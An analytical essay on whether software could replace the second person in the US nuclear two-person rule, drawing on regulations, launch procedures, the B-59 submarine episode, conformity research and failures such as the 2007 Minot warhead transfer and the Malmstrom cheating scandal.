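# Can Software Replace the Second Person in the Nuclear Two-Person Rule?

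## What the two-person rule requires

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to carry out a critical step in its use alone. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to detect an incorrect act (a mistake) or an unauthorized act (a deliberate step taken without a valid order or permission). US regulations call this the two-person concept, and older documents call it the two-man rule. It applies to mechanics in a storage vault and to officers at a launch console. Military crews are getting smaller, and designers have planned for some nuclear-capable aircraft, including the B-21 bomber, to be able to fly without a crew. Could an automated check, meaning hardware or software that blocks a step until set conditions are met, replace the second person?

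Whether software can replace the second person depends first on what the rule requires of that person, and the US Air Force has published the most detailed statement of this. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gave the rule's purpose as ensuring that one person alone "cannot perform" a wrong or unauthorized step on a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or a certified critical component. People still quote that sentence, but the instruction is no longer in force. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced it, combining it with four other instructions, and was amended in April 2022. That edition appears to be current, since the European command's supplement to it, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023), was still based on it when the command revised the supplement in March 2024.

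The new text aims more modestly to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do these things. This fits the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, with no absolute assurance that it will not occur. The official aim is therefore to reduce one person's opportunities to do harm and make them easier to detect. A machine replacing the second person would not have to be perfect to serve that aim.

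### Who may serve on a team

A commander authorizes each member of a two-person team, and a supervisor verifies that the member meets five requirements. In the current U.S. Air Force instruction, each member must:

1. hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, the military's screening scheme for nuclear duty;
2. know the nuclear surety requirements of the task (surety is the military's name for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together);
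3. be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly;
4. have completed nuclear surety training;
5. have been designated to perform the task.

The ability to detect an error promptly matters most to whether software can replace the second person, because it rules out a partner who is merely present. The partner must know the correct procedure to notice a departure from it, and must notice in time to stop it. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, treats this requirement as a substantive change to the rule. A 1979 report for a Navy weapons center listed a two-man rule for access to nuclear material without the requirement, while Air Force instructions have included it since at least 1993. Pedersen concludes that watching a colleague work was no longer enough. He compares one service's report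 with another service's regulation, however, so his comparison cannot date the change with any confidence.

The Air Force does not put a number on "promptly", and its chapter on the rule sets no minimum share of errors that a partner must catch. Elsewhere in the same instruction, it does grade a weapon system's risk by the lifetime probability of an adverse nuclear event, on a scale from one in ten to one in one trillion.

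The reliability program addresses a different risk, that the partner may be a threat. The Mobility Forum's *Safe, Secure, and Reliable* quotes the Air Force manual, which lists the program's main parts as screening, a personnel security investigation, and continuous evaluation while the person holds the duty, all aimed at insider threats. The Air Force issued a manual for the program on April 3, 2024, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force manual on the nuclear weapons personnel reliability program* (2024). Pedersen illustrates the qualities such screening looks for with the parallel program for chemical weapons, which requires emotional and mental stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training. He quotes a 1987 military report that described the chemical and nuclear requirements as the same.

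The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants design, build and dismantle the warheads, has its own version of these rules. Pedersen reports that its safety manual applies a two-person concept so that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. Its staff come under a separate Human Reliability Program. The department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order approved that August, requires compliance with the program wherever it applies.

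Some of the Air Force's conditions concern the pair rather than the individual. Two people who both hold only interim certification may not form a team, although either may work with a fully certified partner. The Department of Defense also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from any team that could get near a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how a weapon might be vulnerable to deliberate unauthorized detonation, and the department keeps that knowledge separate from physical access, however trustworthy the person may be.

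### No-lone zones and the duty to step in

A no-lone zone is an area that nobody may occupy alone because a weapon or critical component is within reach. Units mark these zones at entry points inside the building and post nothing outside that would reveal their location. The guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside. A visitor who does not qualify for a team may enter to do a specific job, but only if escorted by a full two-person team whose members could recognize a wrong act by the visitor.

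Under the U.S. Air Force instruction, personnel must report a violation whenever they find that somebody alone in a no-lone zone could have damaged or tampered with a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, even if nobody touched anything. A momentary breach is not a violation if nobody had the opportunity to do anything wrong. Partners may briefly lose sight of each other where constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. In a group of three or more, one person may step into a lavatory inside the zone if the compartment gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is and why.

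Team members must also enforce the rule from the start of a task until authorized personnel relieve them or they have secured the weapon. They must take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop an incorrect procedure or unauthorized act, and report deviations to a supervisor at once. As first issued in March 2020, the U.S. Air Force instruction made a service member's failure to follow these provisions a violation of Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers disobeying orders and regulations. The 2013 instruction had similar language. The 2022 amendment removed the 2020 language from the preamble and from the chapter on the rule, though compliance remains mandatory.

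### When the rule gives way

In 2013, the U.S. Air Force allowed deviations from the two-person rule on two grounds, and both still apply. The first is that the safety rules for a particular weapon system specifically authorize the deviation. For instance, the Air Force plainly allows for lone pilots, since it bars only those with interim certification from flying a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. The second is an emergency that immediately threatens personnel safety or the security of a weapon, weapon system or critical component. War plan exercises do not count as emergencies.

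The 2020 edition added a third ground, for maintenance at missile launch centers. Once crews have removed all critical components from the center, a single qualified person may monitor the door, as long as two combination locks secure the entrance and nobody knows both combinations. The locks and divided combinations replace a second person only after the critical components are gone.

The storage rules contain a similar exception. A unit may protect certified critical components without a two-person team if it keeps them in an alarmed vault that no individual can open alone, or if it fits them with approved tamper detection indicators, which are seals that show whether someone has been inside. Under the U.S. Air Force text of March 2020, however, the seals could not replace two-person control of certain codes and coded devices, including those used to pass an operational code that nobody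 can overwrite. A plausible reason is that a seal reveals tampering only afterward, when someone can still inspect and recertify a part but cannot undo the exposure of a code.

### How the rule works in a launch

The rule binds everyone below the President, whom the Department of Defense describes as the sole authority for the employment of US nuclear weapons. Everyone further down carries out or passes on a decision that one person is entitled to make. What they check is whether the order is genuine and the steps are correct. (Whether they may also judge the order itself is a separate matter.)

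Two officers staff each underground Minuteman launch center, which controls land-based intercontinental missiles. When a launch order arrives, both authenticate it, which means checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it. Two locks, one for each officer, secure what they need for the next steps, so neither can get it alone. Each officer then turns a key. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short interval allowed. In normal operation, a second launch center with two more officers must also agree before the missiles launch. The procedure therefore needs four people in two places, and much of the enforcement comes from distance and wiring rather than anyone's vigilance.

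Submarines have instead relied on involving many people in a launch. Pedersen summarizes the procedure from a 1987 Brookings Institution study, *Managing Nuclear Operations*, so the account is second-hand and decades old. An announcement tells the entire crew that launch orders have arrived. Two teams of officers verify the orders, and neither team includes the commanding officer, the weapons officers or the navigator. Crew members with no part in the launch sequence then hand the launch keys to those who carry it out, who operate their switches in the proper order.

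The same study noted that submarine weapons did not then have permissive action links, coded locks that prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The reason given was that a launch already required so many people that an accidental one was very unlikely. This is an early case of planners treating human and technical checks as partly interchangeable, here with people taking the place of the coded lock.

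### From bank vaults to nuclear weapons

Requiring two people for a sensitive act is much older than nuclear weapons. Pedersen's earliest example of using the practice to protect property is a gold shipment from London to Paris in 1855. The railway company carried the gold in safes with two locks that took different keys, and tried to ensure that no one on the train had both. Thieves got in anyway, with the help of company employees.

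Bankers later wrote the practice down. In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised safe deposit companies to have two people present whenever they opened or closed their vaults, and to have a second employee confirm the setting of the time lock. The committee cared mainly about liability, since a company that could show careful procedure could better defend itself when a customer claimed that valuables had vanished. By 1914 a Chicago company could describe to the courts, as routine practice, boxes that needed two keys, one held by the customer and one by the company. Dual control stops one dishonest person but does much less against two who cooperate, a weakness that had been clear since 1855.

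The first nuclear uses are harder to date. The reference article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* places the two-man rule in the late 1950s, near the end of the Eisenhower administration. Fred Iklé, who studied the risk of accidental or unauthorized detonation at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, gave a compatible account many years later. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, he recalled that before 1957 a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon, and that his study recommended coded locks and two people in charge of critical controls at all times. *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018) dates his memorandum to October 1958 and confirms that it proposed locks. Its short description does not mention the two people, so the only source here for that recommendation is Iklé's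 memory of his own influence.

Pedersen found no nuclear document on the subject earlier than June 1962, when President Kennedy issued a memorandum on permissive action links (coded locks) for weapons assigned to NATO. An attachment by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed guarding against "an individual psychotic" first among the locks' purposes. The gap between the late 1950s and 1962 is probably only in the published record, since Pedersen searched only open literature and military practice often begins before documents about it appear there. The two-person rule and the coded lock came from the same fear of a single person with access to a weapon.

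### The standards above the rule

The two-person rule is one means to a broader end, which the Department of Defense sets out in four surety standards. They call for "positive measures" to:

1. keep a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is caught up in an accident or incident, or if a crew jettisons it;
2. stop anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
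3. prevent inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
4. prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that may result in the loss of a weapon or in its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing.

The fourth standard used to require only adequate security for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense announced the change in a December 2024 press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, in which the senior acquisition official Deborah Rosenblum said that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The department revised them because weapon systems designed during the Cold War were using more digital technology.

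The new wording is official policy, but the documents needed to put it into effect do not all seem to be in place. The department specified that changes to the standards would take effect only after it published new implementing documents and the services revised their own. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a short policy directive from January of that year, implements the 2024 instruction but still cites a Pentagon safety manual from 2014. The Air Force's detailed instruction still contains the old fourth standard.

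None of the four standards mentions a second person. The department defines positive measures as a combination of procedures, safeguards and design features, which allows for software as well as people. The obstacle to an automated partner is the lower-level Air Force instruction, which defines a team as "at least two individuals" and requires them to pass a screening program designed for people. The Air Force could rewrite that sentence without changing the standards if it could show that the result still met them.

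The regulations described here are American and do not set out the rules that Britain, France, Russia, China or the other nuclear-armed states apply to their own weapons. The one provision that reaches abroad allows foreign nationals to join a two-person team at allied bases where US units keep custody of the weapons, if their government puts them through an equivalent reliability program. Pedersen's search turned up only Western sources, which he had not intended, and he thought that more focused research might find others. His result is therefore poor evidence about what those states do or how much they have published. The closest thing to an international norm in his review is an International Atomic Energy Agency report that recommends that members of two-person teams switch partners to reduce complacency.

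## What the second person contributes

No program could meet personnel requirements written for people, so it is fairer to compare software with the second person by what that person does. A second officer at a launch console or a second technician in a storage vault performs seven functions at once, some of which a machine could take over far more easily than others.

Five of the second person's seven contributions come from the regulations and launch procedures: noticing an incorrect act, authenticating the order, supplying a second physical action, intervening, and reporting. The other two come from having another person there. People who know a colleague can see them may decide against misconduct, and two people who act together share responsibility for the result.

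Most of these functions depend on independent judgment, which means reaching one's own conclusion about an act or order from one's own look at the evidence, with the power to refuse. It has four parts:

1. own evidence: the partner examines the act or message directly and does not rely on a colleague's account of it;
2. own competence: the partner knows enough to tell a correct act from an incorrect one;
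3. own motives: the partner does not share a colleague's reason for doing wrong, whether that reason is malice, fear or hurry;
4. power to refuse: the partner can keep the step from going ahead.

| Function | What the partner does | Parts of independent judgment it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Being seen | Gives a colleague reason to expect that misconduct will come to light | Evidence, competence, motives |
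| Noticing | Recognizes a wrong step in time | Evidence, competence |
| Authenticating | Confirms that the order is genuine | Evidence, competence, motives |
| Second physical action | Turns a second key or opens a second lock | Power to refuse |
| Intervening | Stops a wrong step | All four |
| Reporting | Informs a supervisor | Evidence, competence, motives |
| Sharing responsibility | Answers for the act afterward | All four |

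The second physical action protects the weapon only because somebody can withhold it. A motor could easily turn the second key, but if it did so every time an officer turned the first, the safeguard would be gone. Pedersen separates engineered forms of two-person control, such as a vault with several locks, from human forms, which depend on people following a procedure. A launch center combines both forms. The distance between the keys forces two people to take part, and each has to decide whether to turn a key.

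Motives are harder to secure than evidence or competence. Screening is the main tool, but the U.S. Air Force has also divided duties so that one person's motives matter less. In 2013 it required that the people who stored and accounted for tamper seals not be the ones who installed them. Neither measure helps much against coercion. Pedersen recounts a 2004 bank robbery in Belfast in which robbers seized relatives of two officials who held vault keys. Both men then let the robbers in. Software cannot be coerced through threats to relatives, but the people who write and maintain it can be.

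Replacing the second person with software would also shift responsibility from an officer, whom a commander can discipline for letting a wrong act pass, to the people who built, approved and maintained the program. Because the program itself can't be disciplined, they would have to answer for its errors, probably long after they had made the relevant choices.

### A valid order and a sane one

In a launch center, the two-person rule requires partners to judge only whether an act matches a valid order. Judging whether the order is lawful, or whether the person who gave it is sane, is a much broader task that would require knowing the president's reasons, the state of the war and the likely effects of the strike.

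US doctrine leaves the wider question to those above the crew. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's concurrence to order a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces this sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council policy. According to Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, President Truman introduced the practice to limit what his generals could do. The two-person rule is one of the older reforms, which she says were aimed at rogue commanders and mistakes, while current proposals concentrate on preventing an unwise first strike.

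The launch message gives the crew little basis for wider judgment. According to Knight-Boyle, a command center, probably the one at the Pentagon, confirms the president's identity with a code from a card and converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message includes the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Crew members take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. They learn almost nothing about why the president gave the order or whether an attack on the United States is under way.

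Major Harold Hering ran into this limit in late 1973, while training for a missile crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base. Ron Rosenbaum's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (Slate, 2011) recounts that Hering asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him out of the class. Hering argued before a board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders, and the Air Force replied that the information he wanted was beyond his "need to know". It discharged him in 1975.

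Hering and the Air Force disagreed about what he had asked for. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the key, which would have made his own opinion of the order part of the launch procedure. Hering denied this in a 2017 radio interview, saying that he had always been committed to following orders and had wanted to know what checks existed on the president's decision. On either account, the Air Force refused to make a crew member's view of the president part of the job.

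Knight-Boyle notes that military law requires all service members, including launch officers, to obey legal orders and disobey illegal ones. But launch officers lack the information to tell which kind they have received, and the political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that an order arriving through the chain of command is presumed legal. In practice, the duty to question an order falls on the senior officers at the command center and on the head of US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear operations. One former head, General Robert Kehler, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask the president for more information before doing anything else. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Replacing one launch officer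 with software would leave these senior officers, and their duty to question orders, in place.

### The partner as a last moral check

Rosenbaum argues that a launch officer's job doesn't end with authentication. He points out that the procedure confirms the president's identity but not the president's state of mind, and he asks whether an order to kill millions of people can ever be sane. On this view, each person with a key has a last chance to refuse. Hering told an interviewer that he did have a need to know "because I am a human being".

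Senior officials have sometimes wanted people in the chain of command to hesitate. Knight-Boyle reports that in 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behavior, told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave similar advice near the end of President Trump's first term. Neither man could have compelled anyone to wait, so both relied on officers' willingness to pause over an authentic order, which a program built to compare codes would accept without delay.

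The moral check looks weak among missile crews, though, because the Air Force has removed people who seemed likely to exercise it. The D.C. Circuit's *Vandermolen v. Stetson* (1977) describes a lieutenant who accepted the missiles' value as a deterrent but objected morally to taking a direct part in their use. In April 1970 a faculty board recommended removing him from missile-officer training. His case and Hering's are both about half a century old and cannot establish how today's officers would behave, but they suggest that the officers most likely to refuse on moral grounds would not often reach the console.

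The voting arrangement weakens the check further. Five crews of two officers control a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and Knight-Boyle reports that votes from any two crews are enough to launch them. Blocking an authentic order would therefore take refusals in at least four of the five crews. One officer's refusal could withhold only one crew's vote, which would not stop the launch. A single refusal could matter more on a submarine, where a launch reportedly needs the captain and three other officers, or on a bomber with a small crew.

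Some also argue that the check would be undesirable even if it worked. Rosenbaum acknowledges the official position that crews who debated their orders would weaken deterrence and might invite attack. Knight-Boyle quotes a different objection from the legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts, who consider it unreliable and constitutionally troubling to depend on military disobedience without clear legal backing.

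The official rule does not require the second person to exercise a moral veto, so a substitute could comply without one. But removing the person would also remove any chance that they would refuse on moral grounds. That chance is small in a missile squadron, and nobody can quantify it, but authentication software would not replace it.

### Partners who add less than they seem to

Suppose one officer compares the codes and announces that they match, and the other agrees without looking. Two qualified people are present and two keys turn, but only one person has judged the order. The second officer still provides company, a physical action and somebody to share the blame, but has no evidence of their own that the codes match. The Air Force requires each partner to be *able* to detect an incorrect act. This officer is able to, so the team could meet the requirement on paper even though only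 one of them checked the codes.

Software can fail in the same way. A program that releases a lock when an officer types in that the codes match has only copied the officer's conclusion. It would at least add a separate check if it read the message and compared the codes itself.

A technician who knows the procedure thoroughly and watches every step, but cannot block the next one by refusing, can still notice and report an unauthorized act, and probably deter one. That may be nearly as good as a veto where there is time to act on the report, as with tampering in a storage vault. It is worth very little in a launch, because land-based missiles can leave as soon as two minutes after crews receive the order, according to Knight-Boyle, and nobody can recall or disarm them. An automated check that only sounded an alarm would have the same limitation.

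The most awkward case is a false message that both officers believe. Both have read it and know the procedure, neither wants an unauthorized launch, and both are free to refuse. The public in Hawaii faced a similar situation in January 2018, when an emergency worker pushed the wrong button and phones across the state displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The correction by text message took 38 minutes. A resident who checked a neighbor's phone would have seen the same warning. The military had separate sensors and could confirm that it had detected no missile.

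What counts as "own evidence" therefore depends on the danger. A second look at the same message is enough to catch a colleague's misreading, but catching a false message takes a second source. The US warning system is meant to provide one by comparing satellites that detect the heat of a launch with ground radars that track the missile in flight, which rely on different physics. Launch officers have a more limited second source, a sealed card. It can expose a forged order, because a forger would not have the matching codes, but not a genuine order that a president gave because of a false warning.

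### What Arkhipov did on submarine B-59

The best-known story about a second person preventing nuclear war comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On October 27, 1962, American ships and aircraft were trying to force the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain was Valentin Savitsky, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard. When the story reached a wide audience in 2002, the *Lawrence Journal-World* quoted the director of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The witnesses' accounts are less clear-cut than popular retellings, which often add a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone said no.

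Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, says the decision was made while the submarine was submerged. In his account, translated as the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, depth charges were exploding beside the hull, the air was foul and men were fainting. Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready and shouted that war might already have started. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no vote and does not report what either man advised.

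Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and was not aboard B-59, gave a different account in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarized. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced, and Savitsky was on the conning tower when American aircraft dazzled him with searchlights and fired past the boat. Believing he was under attack, he called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway and delayed him. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

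Two other crew members, the navigator Viktor Mikhailov and the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko, also left recollections. According to Peace News, the historian Serhii Plokhy found that both men recalled Savitsky ordering the torpedo readied, then changing his mind and agreeing to surface, which supports Orlov's account. The National Security Archive reads their accounts as confirming that Savitsky called for a dive and for the torpedo, and notes that neither man witnessed the exchange on the tower. Savitsky may have come close to using the weapon twice that night, or the witnesses may have remembered one episode in two different ways.

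Arkhipov claimed no role for himself. In his 1997 Moscow talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said that the searchlights had left the captain physically unable to give orders, and that once the captain could see again, it became clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat. He described the emergency dive only as something that could have happened. His silence about his own role is weak evidence against the other accounts, because he was angry that the press had published the story, which he regarded as an attempt to defame Soviet commanders. Savitsky had died by then and could not give his own version.

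The accounts agree that Savitsky came close and that Arkhipov was beside him or consulted. They disagree about what Arkhipov contributed, which matters for anyone hoping to automate his role. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov had evidence that the captain lacked because he stayed on the tower and kept watching. A good sensor might have supplied the same evidence. In Orlov's version, both men had been through the same explosions and bad air, so anything Arkhipov contributed came from his judgment, his temperament, and a rank that made the captain listen.

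Arkhipov has no formal veto in either version, but the torpedo officer may have been able to block a launch. The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that on each submarine a designated officer slept beside the torpedo and alone carried the keys needed to load it. Nobody knows whether the officer on B-59 would have refused.

The crew also did not know that the US Navy had announced it would drop small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The State Department passed the notice to Moscow, but the Soviet submarine commanders said in later interviews that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). A second, third or fourth officer would have heard the same explosions without knowing they were a signal.

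B-59 also blurs the distinction between a valid order and a wise one. Savitsky had no order from Moscow to fire, but the National Security Archive reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. His authority therefore depended on what was happening outside the boat. Arkhipov made the same point about the written instructions for conventional weapons, which allowed their use in response to an armed attack and so depended on how the commander read the situation. When superiors delegate authority conditionally, a checker has to judge the situation just to decide whether an act is authorized. A coded lock that only Moscow could open would have avoided this problem by removing the captain's discretion. It would have blocked the torpedo, but it would not have corrected his belief that he was at war.

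### How one dissenter affects other people

If Arkhipov did change Savitsky's mind, he did so by disagreeing in person. Two series of experiments measured how much one person's dissent can move others. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. When each participant faced the experimenter alone, 14 of 40 refused to go all the way. Milgram then seated each participant with two actors posing as fellow participants. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. This time, 36 of 40 participants stopped before the end.

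In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked small groups of students to say which of three lines matched another line in length, which people found easy alone. All but one of the students in each group worked for Asch, and on 12 of 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer aloud. The real participants went along with the majority on about 37 percent of those trials. When one of Asch's helpers gave the correct answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when a lone dissenter gave an answer further from the truth than the majority's. When an ally who had been answering correctly joined the majority partway through, errors rose sharply again.

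Asch's results suggest that a dissenter helps largely by breaking unanimity, which makes it easier for other people to trust their own eyes. The evidence on whether a dissenter helps people defy authority is less settled. In a partial replication of Milgram's experiment published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped every session at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Seventy percent of participants were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5 percent for Milgram. The NESS (2008), a science blog, reported that this difference was not statistically significant. When participants first watched one actor refuse, 63 percent were still ready to continue, which was not a significant drop either.

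Burger expected the refusal to matter. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2017), he reasoned that people in an unfamiliar situation look for information about how to behave, and that a person who refuses shows them they can stop. The effect may have been weak because he used one refuser, while Milgram used two in succession. In *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, Miller (2009) argues that the two procedures differed too much to explain the result clearly. One defiant colleague may therefore be much less persuasive than Milgram's 36 out of 40 suggests.

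Launch officers differ from the participants in all these studies because they rehearse the task constantly and know exactly what their superiors expect of them. In a two-person launch center, one officer's refusal also stops that crew's vote, whether or not it persuades the other officer. Persuasion matters more where one person holds most of the authority and others can only advise, as on B-59 or in a conference where a general asks the president to explain an order.

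## How well two people check each other

A partner can object only to a wrong act they notice, and people in nuclear units have sometimes missed very large errors. To judge an automated check fairly, we should therefore compare it with how human partners actually perform, not with the vigilance the regulations describe. No public source appears to give an error rate for two-person teams handling nuclear weapons. The evidence comes from official inquiries into a few serious failures, and from hospitals, where two nurses often check the same drug dose.

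### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 the Air Force was using B-52 bombers to move cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot were supposed to replace the nuclear warheads with dummy payloads first. Each bomber carried two pylons, which are racks of six missiles. On August 29 a team towed out one pylon that colleagues had prepared and another that still held six nuclear warheads, and a B-52 flew both to Louisiana the next day. According to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, more than 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the warheads were missing.

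Munitions staff decided to send a different pylon, but the scheduling slides that the workshops actually used still listed the original one. Four groups should then have caught the mistake by checking the payloads: the team that opened the storage shelter, the towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the flight crew. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) found that the first group checked improperly and the other three did not follow the procedure.

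In the Air Force's own inquiry, *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, Major General Douglas Raaberg blamed a breakdown in training, discipline, supervision and leadership. He told the Senate committee that about 10 people broke five procedures and another 10 to 15 contributed to three scheduling errors. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force's Air University, lists six main mistakes. The totals differ partly because the investigators disagreed about what the rules required. The Defense Science Board lists the crew chief's check as mandatory, while Spencer and colleagues found no technical order requiring it on a flight everyone expected to be non-nuclear.

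The two-person rule applied at the storage shelter. Under local procedure, the first two people had to enter together and read a label inside each missile to identify its payload. One team member testified that he had not seen a colleague making this check, so he asked whether the pylon was "good to go" and accepted the answer that it was. Another denied that anyone had told him to inspect anything. The team had enough people in the shelter, but apparently none of them had read the labels.

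One person outside the shelter did object, a supervisor in the maintenance bay. She told the towing section's assistant chief that the pylon had never been through her shop. He telephoned the team, looked at another schedule and a whiteboard, and decided that she was wrong. But a colleague had filled in the whiteboard from notes taken at a meeting where the slides already listed the wrong pylon. None of these checks gave the assistant chief more direct evidence about the missiles themselves.

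A tracking program at the base also listed the warheads correctly. The munitions control center could look up each pylon in it, but the controller approved the move without doing so. He testified that nobody had trained him to consult the program, and his supervisor confirmed this. The program could not block the move, whereas a true automated check would have withheld approval until the record matched the schedule.

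The bomber's radar navigator had the last chance at Minot to catch the error, but he inspected only one missile, on the pylon with the dummy payloads. Some members of his squadron believed that "spot checking" had become a habit there. The squadron had also assigned the smallest permitted crew, so there was no second weapons-qualified navigator.

The aircraft stood at Barksdale for nine hours without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. Then a towing crew followed the checklist and found the warheads, although they had as much reason as anyone at Minot to expect dummies. A false expectation therefore can't explain the whole failure, since the check worked once somebody carried it out.

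### Leaving it to somebody else

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané measured it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sitting in separate rooms heard, over an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62 percent among those who believed one other person could hear, and to 31 percent among those who believed four others could.

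The same thing can happen in a series of checks, because each checker knows that somebody else has looked or will look. Raaberg found that people throughout the munitions squadron "assumed the other was doing their job", and he summed up the supervisors' failure as too much trust and no verification. Adding a fifth check to such a process could make the people doing the first four less careful.

Nobody tested the Minot crews for diffusion of responsibility, however, and some of their conduct has a different explanation. The Defense Science Board found that crews at the B-52 bases had gradually simplified their work without adequate review. The initial inspection should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before anything else began, but crews had started hitching up trailers while it was still under way. Some of the people the board interviewed shared their colleagues' mistaken idea of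 the job, rather than leaving the job to them. They did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

The board wanted crews to sign a formal document, with serial numbers, each time a weapon changed hands. The Air Force still did this for the warheads of land-based missiles but had dropped it for bomber weapons. A signature makes one person answerable, which should help against diffusion of responsibility. It helps much less when everybody misunderstands the check, because each person will sign in good faith. Comparing serial numbers is more useful in that case because somebody has to look at the weapon.

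### When crews fail together

Tired crew members can also fail together. On July 12, 2008, three Minot missile officers fell asleep in a rest area above a launch control center while responsible for classified code components. HeraldNet's *Air Force missile crew falls asleep with launch codes* (2008) reported that the components were obsolete because the Air Force had already put new codes in the missiles. The components were in containers with combination locks that only the crew could open, and investigators found no compromise.

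All three crew members were asleep, so they provided no more vigilance than one person would have, though the locks kept working. The episode also counts in the crew's favor, because they reported themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force removed all three from missile duty, reprimanded them and docked their pay. The magazine later noted that the Air Force also disciplined six other officers, including two squadron commanders, so it evidently did not blame the crew alone.

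Partners do not always report each other so readily. In 2013 the Air Force disciplined two launch crews, one at Minot and one at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, for leaving a blast door open while one officer napped. KSL reported that the Malmstrom officer who had been asleep first lied about the door, then confessed and said her crew commander, the second person in the launch center, had encouraged the lie.

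The largest known case of missile officers covering for one another also came from Malmstrom. Officers there had been sharing answers to monthly proficiency tests by phone. The Defense Department (2014) announced in March of that year that investigators had implicated 100 officers, and a background study puts the number at nearly a fifth of all the Air Force's missile crew members. A team under Lieutenant General James Holmes reviewed 88 of the cases and found evidence of misconduct in 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* broke these down:

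| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test information | 30 |
| Both sent and received answers | 28 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for information but did not get it | 3 |

Four officers were at the center of the cheating ring, and the cheating may have gone back to November 2011. Dozens of officers, all of whom had passed reliability screening, knew about it, but the Air Force found out by accident, when agents investigating alleged drug activity discovered test material on officers' phones.

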